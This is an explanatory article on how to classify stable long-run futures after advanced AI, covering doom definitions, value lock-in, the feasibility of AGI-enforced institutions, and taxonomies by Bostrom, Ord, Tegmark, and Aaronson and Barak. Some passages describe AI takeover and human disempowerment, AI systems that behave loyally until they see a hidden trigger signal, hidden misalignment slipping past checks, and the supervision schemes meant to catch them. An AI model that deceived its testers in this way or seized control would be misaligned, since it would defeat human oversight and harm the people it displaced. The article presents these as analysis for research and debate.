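# Paradise, doom or neither: how to classify stable long-run futures after advanced AI

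## What is being asked when a stable AI future is called paradise or doom?

Advanced artificial intelligence may bring human civilisation into a condition that lasts for a very long time, perhaps millions of years. Researchers in machine learning, economics, political science and philosophy have started to ask what that condition could be and how to judge it. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the announcement of a meeting in Berkeley in May 2026, includes the question "What good stable states might we hope to reach". An earlier meeting in the series had not produced much of an answer. One of its organisers wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025) that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible course of events that respects human interests, but that it is "not obvious we're doomed".

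Two levels of AI capability matter here. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI advanced enough that someone could build a system to perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. This is the working definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains, as the philosopher William MacAskill explains in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* Much of the writing about the very long-run future assumes superintelligence, although the argument of *AGI and Lock-in* requires only AGI.

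Suppose that superintelligent systems take over the world without violence. They cure diseases, end poverty and protect humans, but keep almost everything beyond Earth for themselves. A person in that world might live better than anyone alive today, but humanity would have permanently lost its say over the rest of the reachable universe. Informed people disagree about whether this would be a triumph or a disaster.

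A small poll shows how widely people differ on what counts as doom. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers to pick the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The options ranged from a suffering catastrophe and human extinction, through a thousand people alive forever in a space station and a bloodless AGI takeover with rapidly rising human welfare, to worlds in which every group gains but inequality grows. Of the 21 people who answered, about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom. One respondent chose the gentlest takeover on the list, in which AGI blocks human settlement of space "in a light touch way", because they thought this would greatly reduce the expected value of the long-term future.

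A survey of 21 volunteers on one website shows how the definition of doom changes the probability people give it, though the sample can't represent opinion at large. Respondents gave a median probability of 15% to mass loss of life, given AGI, and the handful who estimated disempowerment without mass loss of life also gave a median of 15%. The median probability of doom was 15% too, because the median respondent didn't count disempowerment as doom. Someone with the same expectations who did count it would have answered closer to 30%.

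PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, warns on its page of doom estimates that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon. *Varieties of Doom* argues that people use "doom" for seven different outcomes and shift between them, which creates an "illusion of deeper agreement" than exists.

Vladimir Nesov's *Levels of Doom* (2025) places disempowerment, in which humanity survives without control over its own future, "on the fence" between doom and a very good future. Some readers assume that extinction must follow from disempowerment, while others picture a pleasant place to live. Nesov observes that many people already feel both powerless and fine, so they see little difference between disempowerment and a very good future. This confusion affects arguments about extinction. A critic who answers a warning about extinction by saying that AIs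 would probably keep some humans around may leave the warning largely intact, because many of the reasons for expecting extinction are also reasons for expecting a permanent loss of control.

### Will it last, how good is it, and compared with what?

Anyone who calls a lasting future paradise or doom has answered three questions, usually without separating them: whether the condition will persist, how good it is, and whether to compare it with today's world, extinction, or the best future that was possible.

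The first question is whether such a future would last. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, describes a baseline in which people voluntarily hand AIs more and more power until AIs control the future and a growing share of its resources. He thinks humans are unlikely to survive that for long. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay suggested an "okayish" possibility in which humans end up as housecats, living among far more powerful creatures and mostly cared for, but doubted that humanity would manage even that. The two differ over how likely this outcome is, though they may agree about how good it would be. In a comment on the doom poll, one reader objected that scenarios in the middle of the scale "are not in a stable equilibrium", since the powerless simply end up dead. Evidence about how AIs behave could in principle settle this forecast, but not whether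 a safe life without power is good enough.

How good a stable future is depends on whose good counts and on what one thinks makes a life good. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* takes a largely utilitarian view and is willing to judge futures by the estimated quality of life of the average person. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, contrasts two other attitudes. On a "humanity forever" view, great futures carry on recognisably human values, and a world run by AI successors looks empty even if nothing in it is cruel. On the "worthy successor" view, which he associates with Dan Faggella, a great future must differ radically from present humanity, possibly in who lives there as well as in what they value. Moorhouse notes that the two camps would work together to prevent the obvious catastrophes but might then disagree profoundly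 about what should come next.

Whether a future is called paradise or doom can depend on what it is compared with, though this often goes unnoticed. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* contains two separate tests. A world passes the first if more than half of its people would prefer being alive to being dead, which is close to a comparison with extinction from the inhabitants' point of view. It passes the second, a comparison with the present, if living there would be preferable, on average, to living in 2025. A grim but bearable world passes the first test and fails the second.

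Neither measures a future against what else could have happened. That comparison requires the idea of the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) gives the number of reachable galaxies as about 4 billion, a figure from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. Moorhouse and MacAskill write in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that a civilisation flourishing across a whole galaxy might be worth billions of times as much as one that never left the solar system. If value grows with scale in that way, a rich and happy Earth that never spreads, or that leaves the galaxies to something worthless, misses nearly all the value it could have achieved.

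Moorhouse warns against hearing "a tiny fraction of what was possible" as "nearly worthless". He thinks his own way of scoring futures, as fractions of the best feasible one, has a "missing mood". A future with a minute score could still be vastly better than today's world, and the joy, freedom and discovery in it "would be entirely real". A reader who hears that people will be far better off than now may make the opposite mistake and assume that little has been lost, when the loss is of a kind that nobody living in that future would notice.

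### End states and trajectories

An end state is a long-run condition of the world whose main features no longer change much. Seth Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, define a trajectory as the path that civilisation takes over the entire future period in which it could continue to exist. An end state is one long stretch of a trajectory, and two trajectories can reach the same end state by very different routes.

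Whether it matters how a society reaches a stable future is a moral question. MacAskill defines an "outcome" as the whole history of a society, to leave room for the view that it does. On that view, if a dictator seizes power and then uses it benevolently, the result cannot be a near-best outcome, however pleasant the later centuries are. Someone who cares only about how lives go would still count the suffering along the way, but it would weigh very little against millions of years of later lives.

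Leaving things as they are may also not be an option. Baum and colleagues examine a status quo trajectory, in which civilisation stays broadly similar to its current state into the distant future, and find it unlikely to persist, especially given long-term astronomical processes. In a few billion years the Sun's expansion will end life on Earth, and to survive, civilisation would have to change enough to leave.

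*Ranking the endgames of AI development* concedes that history looks more like a moral random walk than a stable state, and that technology has tended to speed it up, but gives two main reasons for thinking this could stop. Science probably has an upper limit, so discovery would slow once an explosion of AI-driven research had used up most of what there is to find. A superintelligence in charge would also plausibly have stable values and keep optimising for them. The period considered is 100 to 200 years from now or later. In reply to a comment, the author describes many of the categories as conditions that would dominate the next few centuries or the next millennium, without lasting forever. That is a far weaker claim than one about millions of years. If a bad regime lasts a thousand years and then gives way, most of the value of that trajectory depends on what follows. The same commenter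 pointed out that one category, a major catastrophe, is "an event, not a trajectory", since survivors might recover and go on to almost any of the other conditions.

Stability on the longer timescale still allows for change. Forethought calls a feature of the world very stable when it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. This is the probability a hyper-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things such as the weather as chance. Because the definition applies to individual features, one part of a society can be stable while the rest changes. A constitution might survive for a million years while languages, fashions and governing parties change. A feature can also be stable against some causes of change but not others. If only a certain group of people can alter an institution's values, those values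 are stable against everything except that group's decisions.

Lock-in is the transition into such a condition. Under Forethought's definition, some important feature of the long-run future is notably uncertain before lock-in, and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. Human extinction would be a lock-in event, and so would a scattering of independent groups across space that made global coordination permanently impossible. In value lock-in, the feature is the goals or moral views of powerful actors. This can happen gradually, with no identifiable moment of lock-in.

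The term "lock-in" does not imply that an outcome is good or bad, since people might lock in basic human rights or a cruel ideology. Forethought admits that its definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze someone's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that is still willing to change its mind. MacAskill thinks people should avoid choosing a final design at all, because generation after generation has imagined utopias that look dystopian to its descendants. He wants society to aim for a good waystation, from which it can still change course. A waystation might last a long time and look much like an end state to anyone living in it, but the two differ in which later paths remain open.

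### Four example futures

Four imagined worlds make the disagreements easier to pin down. Each has reached an end state.

In the **Protected Minority**, humans live safely and comfortably while AIs hold nearly all resources and decide where civilisation goes. Nesov thinks the present course of AI development will likely lead to something like this if AIs care about humans at least slightly, because a superintelligence could give people excellent lives using a tiny fraction of the cosmic endowment.

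The **Abundant Liberal World** is rich, free and peaceful. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe such a world, which they call "common-sense utopia". It has a hundred billion people at any time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others, and Earth has become a natural paradise.

In the **Enforced Dictatorship**, a ruler or ruling group has used AI to make its regime permanent. The regime has no foreign enemies left, and its police and soldiers are machines that do not defect. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", by contrast, lasted twelve years, until Germany lost the Second World War. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* cites a stable global totalitarian regime as an example of an existential catastrophe that humanity survives.

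The people of the **Contented Population** want what they have, because someone or something has shaped their desires to fit their circumstances. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a similar future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss who lack meaningful autonomy or growth.

At first sight the four compare as follows.

| Future | Against today's world | Against extinction | Against the best that was possible |
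|---|---|---|---|
| Protected Minority | Better in health, wealth and safety; worse in control | Better | A vast loss, unless what the AIs do with the rest is itself valuable |
| Abundant Liberal World | Far better | Far better | Close to it if freedom and plenty are what matter; a small fraction if scale matters |
| Enforced Dictatorship | Worse in freedom; possibly richer | Depends on whether the lives in it are worth living | A vast loss |
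| Contented Population | Better by its people's own account | Better, if their contentment counts | Depends on what wellbeing is |

Most of these worlds look like successes compared with extinction, but none clearly does compared with the best that was possible. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the Protected Minority and still give it opposite labels. Even if they agreed on the comparison, they could still disagree about how much a civilisation's size matters when judging the Abundant Liberal World, or about whether the Contented Population's satisfaction is worth as much when someone else has arranged it.

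All four cases are assumed to be permanent, though this is disputed for the first. A commenter on Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* thought that the arrangement would depend on a very fragile balance between what the AIs gain and lose from it. In the commenter's view, humans would go extinct, quickly or slowly, if the AIs valued them a little less, and the AIs would share actual power if they valued humans a little more.

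## How stable could a world shaped by advanced AI be?

No regime in history has come close to lasting a million years. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies overran it. This may be because every society eventually changes, or only because past regimes ended for particular reasons, such as a ruler's death or a lost war. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could remove those reasons one by one.

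They assume AGI and make three claims. First, people could preserve a detailed specification of goals far into the future without losing any information. Second, people could build an institution out of AGI systems that would very probably pursue those goals until something outside stopped it or the goals required it to stop. Third, if most of the major economic and military powers backed the institution and it could defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years and perhaps for trillions. The goals could vary widely, so the very long-run future might depend on what people happen to choose early on.

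### What would have to stay fixed

Forethought defines lock-in in general as a large fall in uncertainty about some feature of the long run. Finnveden and colleagues give a more specific definition for values. They say that global value lock-in happens at a certain time if powerful actors might still adopt many different values before then, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They count any such episode that lasts at least millions of years, even if it eventually ends, and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is.

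The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it raises the question of who is unable to make the changes. For example, a ruling council might be able to rewrite its constitution but never want to. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), regards cases like this as central to the idea of lock-in.

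Some writers use a shorter timescale. *Here Are The Pathways*, a 2026 post by the founder of a small organisation that studies lock-in, counts anything that stays stable for centuries, millennia or longer. A regime that lasted a thousand years would qualify, whereas the shortest period Finnveden and colleagues have in mind is a million years.

### Storing a goal

The founders of an institution might want future decisions to stay democratic, or they might want everyone to revere a particular religion. A written constitution is a poor way to preserve such a goal for a million years, because the people who write it can't foresee what later generations will need to ask. Nobody today can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about the dilemmas that new technologies create. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds that could judge situations nobody had imagined.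 These could be whole-brain emulations, which are working digital copies of particular people's brains, or purpose-built AGIs that have spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

Digital error correction would keep the stored mind from decaying. In its simplest form, a computer keeps several copies of each bit, compares them regularly and resets any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on a given day, and the computer keeps five copies and corrects them daily. The stored value changes only if at least three copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 3 in 10³². Over a billion years, the chance of one such error anywhere in a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) is about 1 in 10,000.

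More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. The institution protects computation in a similar way, by running each part of a calculation on several machines and passing on the most common answer. A calculation of *w* steps then takes a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*, which remains manageable even when *w* is huge.

This assumes errors are independent. A meteor that hit the building would destroy all five copies at once, so the institution would also keep copies at distant sites and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy every copy.

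The economist Robin Hanson doubted that immortality leads to stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that software is immortal, yet "it consistently rots". Firms, clubs and nations can also last indefinitely, and their values often change. Error correction addresses only part of this objection. Old software often fails while its files are intact, because the machines and programs around it have changed. Perfect storage doesn't solve that problem, so much depends on how the institution uses what it has stored.

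### Building AGI that carries it out

Rulers have always had to delegate to people with their own desires. AGI systems could do every job an institution needs done to survive, but this helps the institution only if their goals match its own. Making them match is the alignment problem, which is still unsolved.

Finnveden and colleagues suspect that people could solve AI alignment given enough time and effort, and argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem, because human-level systems would be enough. A dominant institution could ban rival AIs, so its own could be slow and expensive, and it could spend heavily on inspecting them. Its AIs' goals also wouldn't have to match its own perfectly. An AI built to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction doesn't have to judge every borderline case as its makers would, as long as it stops clear violations.

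Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks permanent control of superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his reasoning premise by premise. A guarantee of permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs and stay that way for a hundred years or more, which nobody has achieved with any complex software. A system that modifies itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, so no guarantee about its properties would hold for long.

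This would be a serious objection to a guarantee, but Finnveden and colleagues claim only a high probability. They expect aligned systems to make mistakes, but think the institution would survive as long as the mistakes were accidents rather than attempts to bring it down. Bugs are most dangerous when every system shares them. Comparing copies would not reveal a flaw in the original design, because every copy would have it.

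*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems would never help it trample on others. The guarantee would be worth little if one of those systems helped to build a successor without it. In principle, each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the guarantee. But it is already hard to steer one AI system's behaviour reliably, and steering many generations would presumably be harder. The mechanism would also suppress people's ability to modify an AI's goals, which many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents.

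If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AIs are more likely to end up in charge than an ordinary human world is to keep changing as before. They don't discuss whether those AIs could build stable institutions, but the Protected Minority depends on such institutions. The humans in that world are safe only while the AIs, and every successor they build, continue to care about humans a little.

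### Keeping the goal from drifting

Error correction prevents damage to data, but an AI's goals might also shift while its hardware works perfectly, because an AI that acts in the world must learn new facts and adjust its habits. An AGI's values might be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, as human values are, which would make them harder for the institution to protect than goals stored in a separate file. Goals also depend on concepts, and a system whose purpose is to preserve democracy may gradually come to understand "democracy" differently.

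Hanson sees many good reasons to doubt that AIs will have cleanly separable values. Finnveden and colleagues admit they can't rule out drift in individual systems, so they describe an institution that could tolerate it.

For an important decision, the institution would start up a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needed to know. The choice of facts might sway its judgement, so the institution would start many copies, give each one a different summary with the arguments in a different order, and let them compare conclusions. MacAskill likens this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Routine work would go to systems that the institution frequently reset to a tested state. Where a job required long experience, less experienced copies would supervise the worker and block anything catastrophic. (If AI systems have morally important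 interests, some of this treatment could be very wrong, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge.)

The institution would also test its systems in simulated crises. A disloyal system might pass these tests by behaving loyally until it saw a signal that the testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but hard to find. Supervisors would have to step in whenever such a signal appeared, or use interpretability tools to look for disloyal intentions in the system's internal computations.

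It isn't obvious that drift would accumulate. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) consider the argument that AI systems will tend to drift out of alignment because alignment is such a specific condition. Developers would notice and correct open misalignment, so a system would have to drift into hidden misalignment, which is also a specific condition. Some asymmetry would have to favour hidden misalignment over alignment, perhaps that far more goals are compatible with it. If so, frequent checks might mostly remove the drift that is easy to see.

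A persuasive mistake would be harder to catch. Imagine an institution that exists to create as much happiness as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new kind of digital mind is twice as happy for the same energy. The argument is wrong, but all the institution's AIs share the weakness in reasoning that makes it convincing, so fresh copies, supervisors and majority votes all fail to catch the error. The institution then spends the next million years producing minds that don't serve its goal.

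Finnveden and colleagues mention that an institution could take the extreme step of forbidding any thinking that might change its values, even if this halted philosophy. A still more extreme step would be to stop technological and social progress as well. This might keep its values stable, but it could forfeit most of the future's potential value. A civilisation that stopped too early might also be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. If institutions that continue to do philosophy all tend towards the same conclusions, only those that refuse to do so could lock in very different values.

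### Disasters, rebels and rivals

Finnveden and colleagues worry least about natural disasters. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions become global catastrophes mainly because dust blocks sunlight for years, and an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared. Once it had spread into space, its settlements in different galaxies could not stay in contact, but they could all start with the same goals and the same procedure for resolving differences if they met again.

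Rebellions usually succeed when soldiers join them or stand aside. The rulers in the Enforced Dictatorship would not have that weakness, because their soldiers and police would be loyal AGIs. They could even assign an AGI to watch each person. At 2022 prices, computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's would rent for about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expected the cost to fall. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the regime would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction and from leaving to found a rival civilisation in space. They are less sure about cyberattacks, which might do more damage where power is centralised.

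A regime that no one could overthrow might still allow peaceful change. The Abundant Liberal World could use the same machinery that prevents its overthrow to protect elections and free speech, and let its citizens decide nearly everything else.

Competition between societies is harder to eliminate. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), admits that lock-in is one of the weakest parts of his argument for the importance of this century, and calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He expects technology to greatly reduce other sources of change, such as ageing, generational turnover and governments' limited knowledge of what happens in their territory. But a government with perfect control at home could still be attacked from abroad. Karnofsky suggests three ways that threat might disappear.

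In one scenario MacAskill mentions, whoever first develops AI that can automate research gains the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology within months, and dominates everyone else. He also thinks a small lead could quickly become decisive. Hanson has long been sceptical of such sudden takeovers, and thinks none of MacAskill's other scenarios comes close to giving one power permanent control.

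The major powers could also divide up space by treaty. MacAskill describes how AI could enforce such a deal. Each side would align its military and police AIs with the treaty and let the other side verify this by examining the AIs' internal workings. Such verification would require much better interpretability than exists today. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) rates resource-sharing deals between major powers as the most promising kind of early agreement, but also the hardest to bring about.

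Finally, settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. Someone firing a laser at the Milky Way from the Andromeda galaxy would see it as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then, anything that could move would be elsewhere. This argument depends on nothing being able to travel faster than light and on the defenders having already spread out, so a civilisation confined to one planet would have little of this protection. MacAskill adds that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them.

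If competition never ends, the future may still be predictable. Karnofsky describes a galaxy that fills with the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive digital beings, who do little except gather resources. Hanson treats evolution towards the "fittest" values as a separate route to stability, and warns that a central power strong enough to restrain this competition might lock in its own values even sooner. The Abundant Liberal World looks fragile under such competition, because its people spend their wealth on living well and face rivals who spend everything on growth.

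Alien civilisations are the one outside threat that even a regime in complete control of Earth could not suppress in advance. Hanson expects competition from them in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also consider aliens the most likely cause of failure on that timescale, though not within the next few million years.

| What changed past societies | Example | How AI could remove it | What could still bring change |
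|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing and death | Changes of leader in the Soviet Union and communist China | Rulers who don't age; AGI systems that carry on their goals | Minds that change without dying |
| Rebellion | Coups that the army supports or tolerates | Loyal AGI soldiers, police and administrators | A design flaw that every system shares; cyberattacks |
| Foreign intervention | The American fleet whose visit in 1853 led Japan to take up firearms again | World government, enforceable treaties or very strong defences | Rivals on Earth; aliens |
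| New technology | The printing press, which helped Protestantism to spread | One power too dominant for any invention to unseat; eventually, nothing major left to invent | Discoveries made before then |

Removing one of these causes may achieve little while the others remain. Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age.

### What the feasibility argument assumes

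The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe starts with great advantages. AGI already exists and is cheap, and wealthy backers have had time to develop especially stable versions of it. The institution also has uncontested military and economic dominance, at least for a while, and aims to keep it.

They leave open how likely people are to build such an institution, and only briefly discuss whether doing so would be good. Perhaps almost nobody would choose a goal they could never revise, or perhaps most people would agree about what is good after enough thought. They also don't claim that stability would require so much effort. Values might settle on their own once technology had stopped advancing, people had stopped ageing and anyone could easily align AI with any goal.

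Finnveden and colleagues regard the arguments about storage and outside disruption as solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no convincing objection to total stability in those areas, but they can't show that they have identified every source of change. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could safely stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a stable society could last a trillion years, and that the case justifies a probability of at least 20%. These estimates are about whether such a society is possible, and the chance that one will actually exist could be far lower.

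### How a short hold on power could become a long one

MacAskill is more willing to say that lasting effects are likely. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always comes to rest. In his account, people could gain more control over the future through AGI-based institutions, immortality, the design of new beings and the ability to rewrite their own minds. Their plans could also face fewer disruptions if technology matured, power became concentrated, or defence became much easier than attack.

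Immortality matters more when people can also copy themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who could design the population would need even less force. MacAskill expects the subjects of a dictatorship after AGI to support their leader, because someone will have designed them to. The Enforced Dictatorship could then turn into the Contented Population, which would need no surveillance because no one would ever want to rebel.

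People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could choose to become permanently certain of a faith, and less extreme people might follow under social pressure. One self-protecting preference would be enough, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to never lose that wish. The consequences could last for an extremely long time if these people also held power and never died.

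The point of no return could come long before anyone has the technology for permanent control. Suppose the leaders of a world government can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use those years to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". AGI might also drive people to take the first steps, because it would speed up technological and political change so much that leaders might have to stabilise society just to survive their own lifetimes. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* applies the same idea to a more hopeful case, in which a short period of careful reflection leads to a longer one.

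Events can have lasting effects even if nothing stays fixed. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence, the long-run future could differ greatly depending on which country had won, even if the winner's system of government later changed beyond recognition. The first division of star systems could have a similar influence because later trade would start from that distribution, whether the systems went to the first arrivals or the richest bidders.

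MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of this drop to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. If he is right, much about the future would still be undecided in 2100.

Values could also become harder to change even if nobody plans it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions influence users, users influence AI systems and AI systems influence institutions. Each stage slows change further, and the combined effect may be harder to escape than one person's fixed opinions. In networks where a few people have most of the connections, fixed values among those few spread disproportionately to everyone else. This inertia could delay moral change, but nothing in the loop would protect existing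 values against war, new technology or a determined reformer.

### The arithmetic of a million years

Suppose a regime has the same probability *k* of ending in every year. To last *T* years it has to survive each one, so its chance is (1 − *k*)ᵀ. On average it will last about 1/*k* years.

If *k* is one in a million per year, the regime lasts a million years on average. Its chance of lasting that long is only about 37%, because a few very long-lived cases pull up the average. It has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of reaching ten million years and practically no chance of reaching a billion. This value of *k* is roughly the risk that natural disasters pose to humanity today, which Ord puts at about 1 in 10,000 per century.

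A regime has an even chance of lasting *T* years if its yearly risk of failure, *k*, is about 0.69/*T*. For a trillion years, that is about 7 in 10 trillion. No one could establish a failure rate that low from experience, so confidence in a trillion-year regime has to rest on theoretical arguments that it would last.

A lock-in could therefore be extremely stable by human standards and still occupy only a small part of the time in which the universe can support life. Disasters or enemies might end it, but so might an AI whose goals never changed, if it had maintained the lock-in only as a means to another goal and then found a better means. A more intelligent AI might do this sooner.

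A regime that lasts less time can also spread less far, because nothing can travel faster than light. One that lasted a million years could fill the Milky Way but never reach Andromeda. In open space, a regime that lasted a tenth as long could fill at most a thousandth of the volume.

But the yearly risk probably wouldn't stay constant, and this can greatly change how long a regime is likely to last. If the leaders in MacAskill's example face a 5% risk of losing power in their first ten-year term, and the yearly risk never changes, their regime would last about 200 years on average. If each new term is instead twice as long as the one before but carries the same total risk of 5%, the regime has a 42% chance of lasting a million years, which takes 17 terms, and a 15% chance of lasting a trillion years. If the risk per term also halves each time, the chance that the regime never ends is about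 90%. The risk might rise again much later, as energy ran short or the regime met other civilisations.

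## What categories have been proposed for long-run outcomes?

A regime that lasts a trillion years could be wonderful, dreadful or dull. Since the early 2000s, philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have proposed several sets of categories for telling such futures apart. The same future can rank near the top of one set and near the bottom of another, mostly because their creators chose different criteria.

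### Lists of failures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an early list of classes in 2002, which he called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In 2013 he proposed four plainer classes of existential catastrophe, roughly an event that destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future. He sorted them by technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.

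Bostrom describes four ways humanity's long-run future could go wrong. In extinction, humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing and rebuilding, or levels off. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair, for example if machines that feel nothing replace people and run an advanced economy that benefits no one. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and then permanently loses them.

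Some of these classes have little to do with how pleasant life is. A peaceful society that stayed far below technological maturity forever would count as permanent stagnation even if everyone in it were happy. Recognising a flawed realisation, however, requires first deciding what a good one would look like.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the condition in which humanity ends up stuck. Besides extinction, he lists unrecoverable collapse, in which people lose civilisation everywhere and can't rebuild it, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. He divides dystopias by who wants them. A few people may force one on everyone else, people may be unable to organise a way out of one that nobody wants, or a dystopia's own people may want it.

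The Enforced Dictatorship is clearly a dystopia in Ord's classification. In Bostrom's, it is a flawed realisation if the rulers allow technology to advance and a permanent stagnation if they don't.

Neither list distinguishes between better and worse successes. A future that avoids all of Bostrom's classes might be barely acceptable or nearly perfect, and he has no separate names for these outcomes. This is reasonable if the purpose is to prevent disasters, but it leaves most outcomes between doom and paradise unclassified.

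### Worlds described by what happens in them

In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible aftermaths of the attempt to build superintelligence, and gave drawbacks even for the ones that sound pleasant.

| | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence exists and humans survive | Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live in peace because of property rights |
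| | Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
| | Gatekeeper | An AI does only what is needed to stop anyone from building another superintelligence, which holds back technology forever |
| | Protector god | An AI looks after human happiness but hides so well that many people doubt it exists |
| | Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use what it invents for good or ill |
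| | Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like caged animals and lament their fate |
| Superintelligence replaces humans | Conquerors | AIs decide that humans are a threat or a nuisance and get rid of them |
| | Descendants | AIs give humans a graceful exit, and people see them as worthy children |
| No superintelligence | Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds live in peace without private property and with a guaranteed income |
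| | 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research |
| | Reversion | Society goes back to a pre-industrial way of life |
| | Self-destruction | Humanity wipes itself out by other means first |

Tegmark compares these worlds by asking of each whether superintelligence exists, whether humans exist, whether humans are in control, safe and happy, and whether there is any consciousness. He doesn't combine the answers into a score. The benevolent dictator and zookeeper worlds get the same answers on control and safety, since in both an AI holds all the power and protects the humans, but they differ in how people feel about living under it.

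Readers can agree on which of Tegmark's worlds a future matches and still disagree about whether they want it. For example, someone who mainly fears superintelligence may find the gatekeeper world attractive, but Bostrom would class it as permanent stagnation if technology stops too early.

In *Five Worlds of AI*, a blog post from April 2023, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak instead use a short decision tree. The first question is whether AI progress stalls, as it did for nuclear power. If it does, the result is AI-Fizzle. If not, the next question is whether civilisation recognisably continues.

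In Aaronson and Barak's classification, if civilisation recognisably continues, AI has an effect comparable to the industrial revolution and people still use it as a tool. They call this world Futurama if the change is mostly for the better, and AI-Dystopia if AI brings mass surveillance and job losses, enriches a tiny elite and leaves people unable to resist oppression by refusing orders. If civilisation doesn't recognisably continue, AIs become something like an alien species. In Singularia, they treat humans the way benevolent gods might and provide unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse, they are hostile or indifferent, and humans go extinct.

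The tree starts with questions about events and ends with one about value. Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on similar technical assumptions, and Aaronson and Barak accept that different people could give the same future either name. They compare this to the present, which some people see as a time when billions have escaped poverty and others see as a time of inequality and continued suffering.

Several readers questioned these categories. The physicist John Preskill asked about a world in which everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson replied that it probably belonged in Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards that life as "heaven, hell, or neither". Another reader said the list lacked a world that changes quickly in a complicated mixture of good and bad ways, so that its overall worth is a matter of opinion. A third objected that the line between Singularia and Paperclipalypse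 depends on what happens to humans, and thought the important question was whether any beings at all would have interesting and joyful lives.

Aaronson and Barak borrowed the idea of five worlds from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible answers to open problems in complexity theory. Exactly one of Impagliazzo's worlds is real, and which one it is never changes. AI worlds can mix, however, and Aaronson and Barak expect that humanity could move from one to another, so their worlds are not necessarily end states. For example, Futurama could last 80 years and then turn into Singularia.

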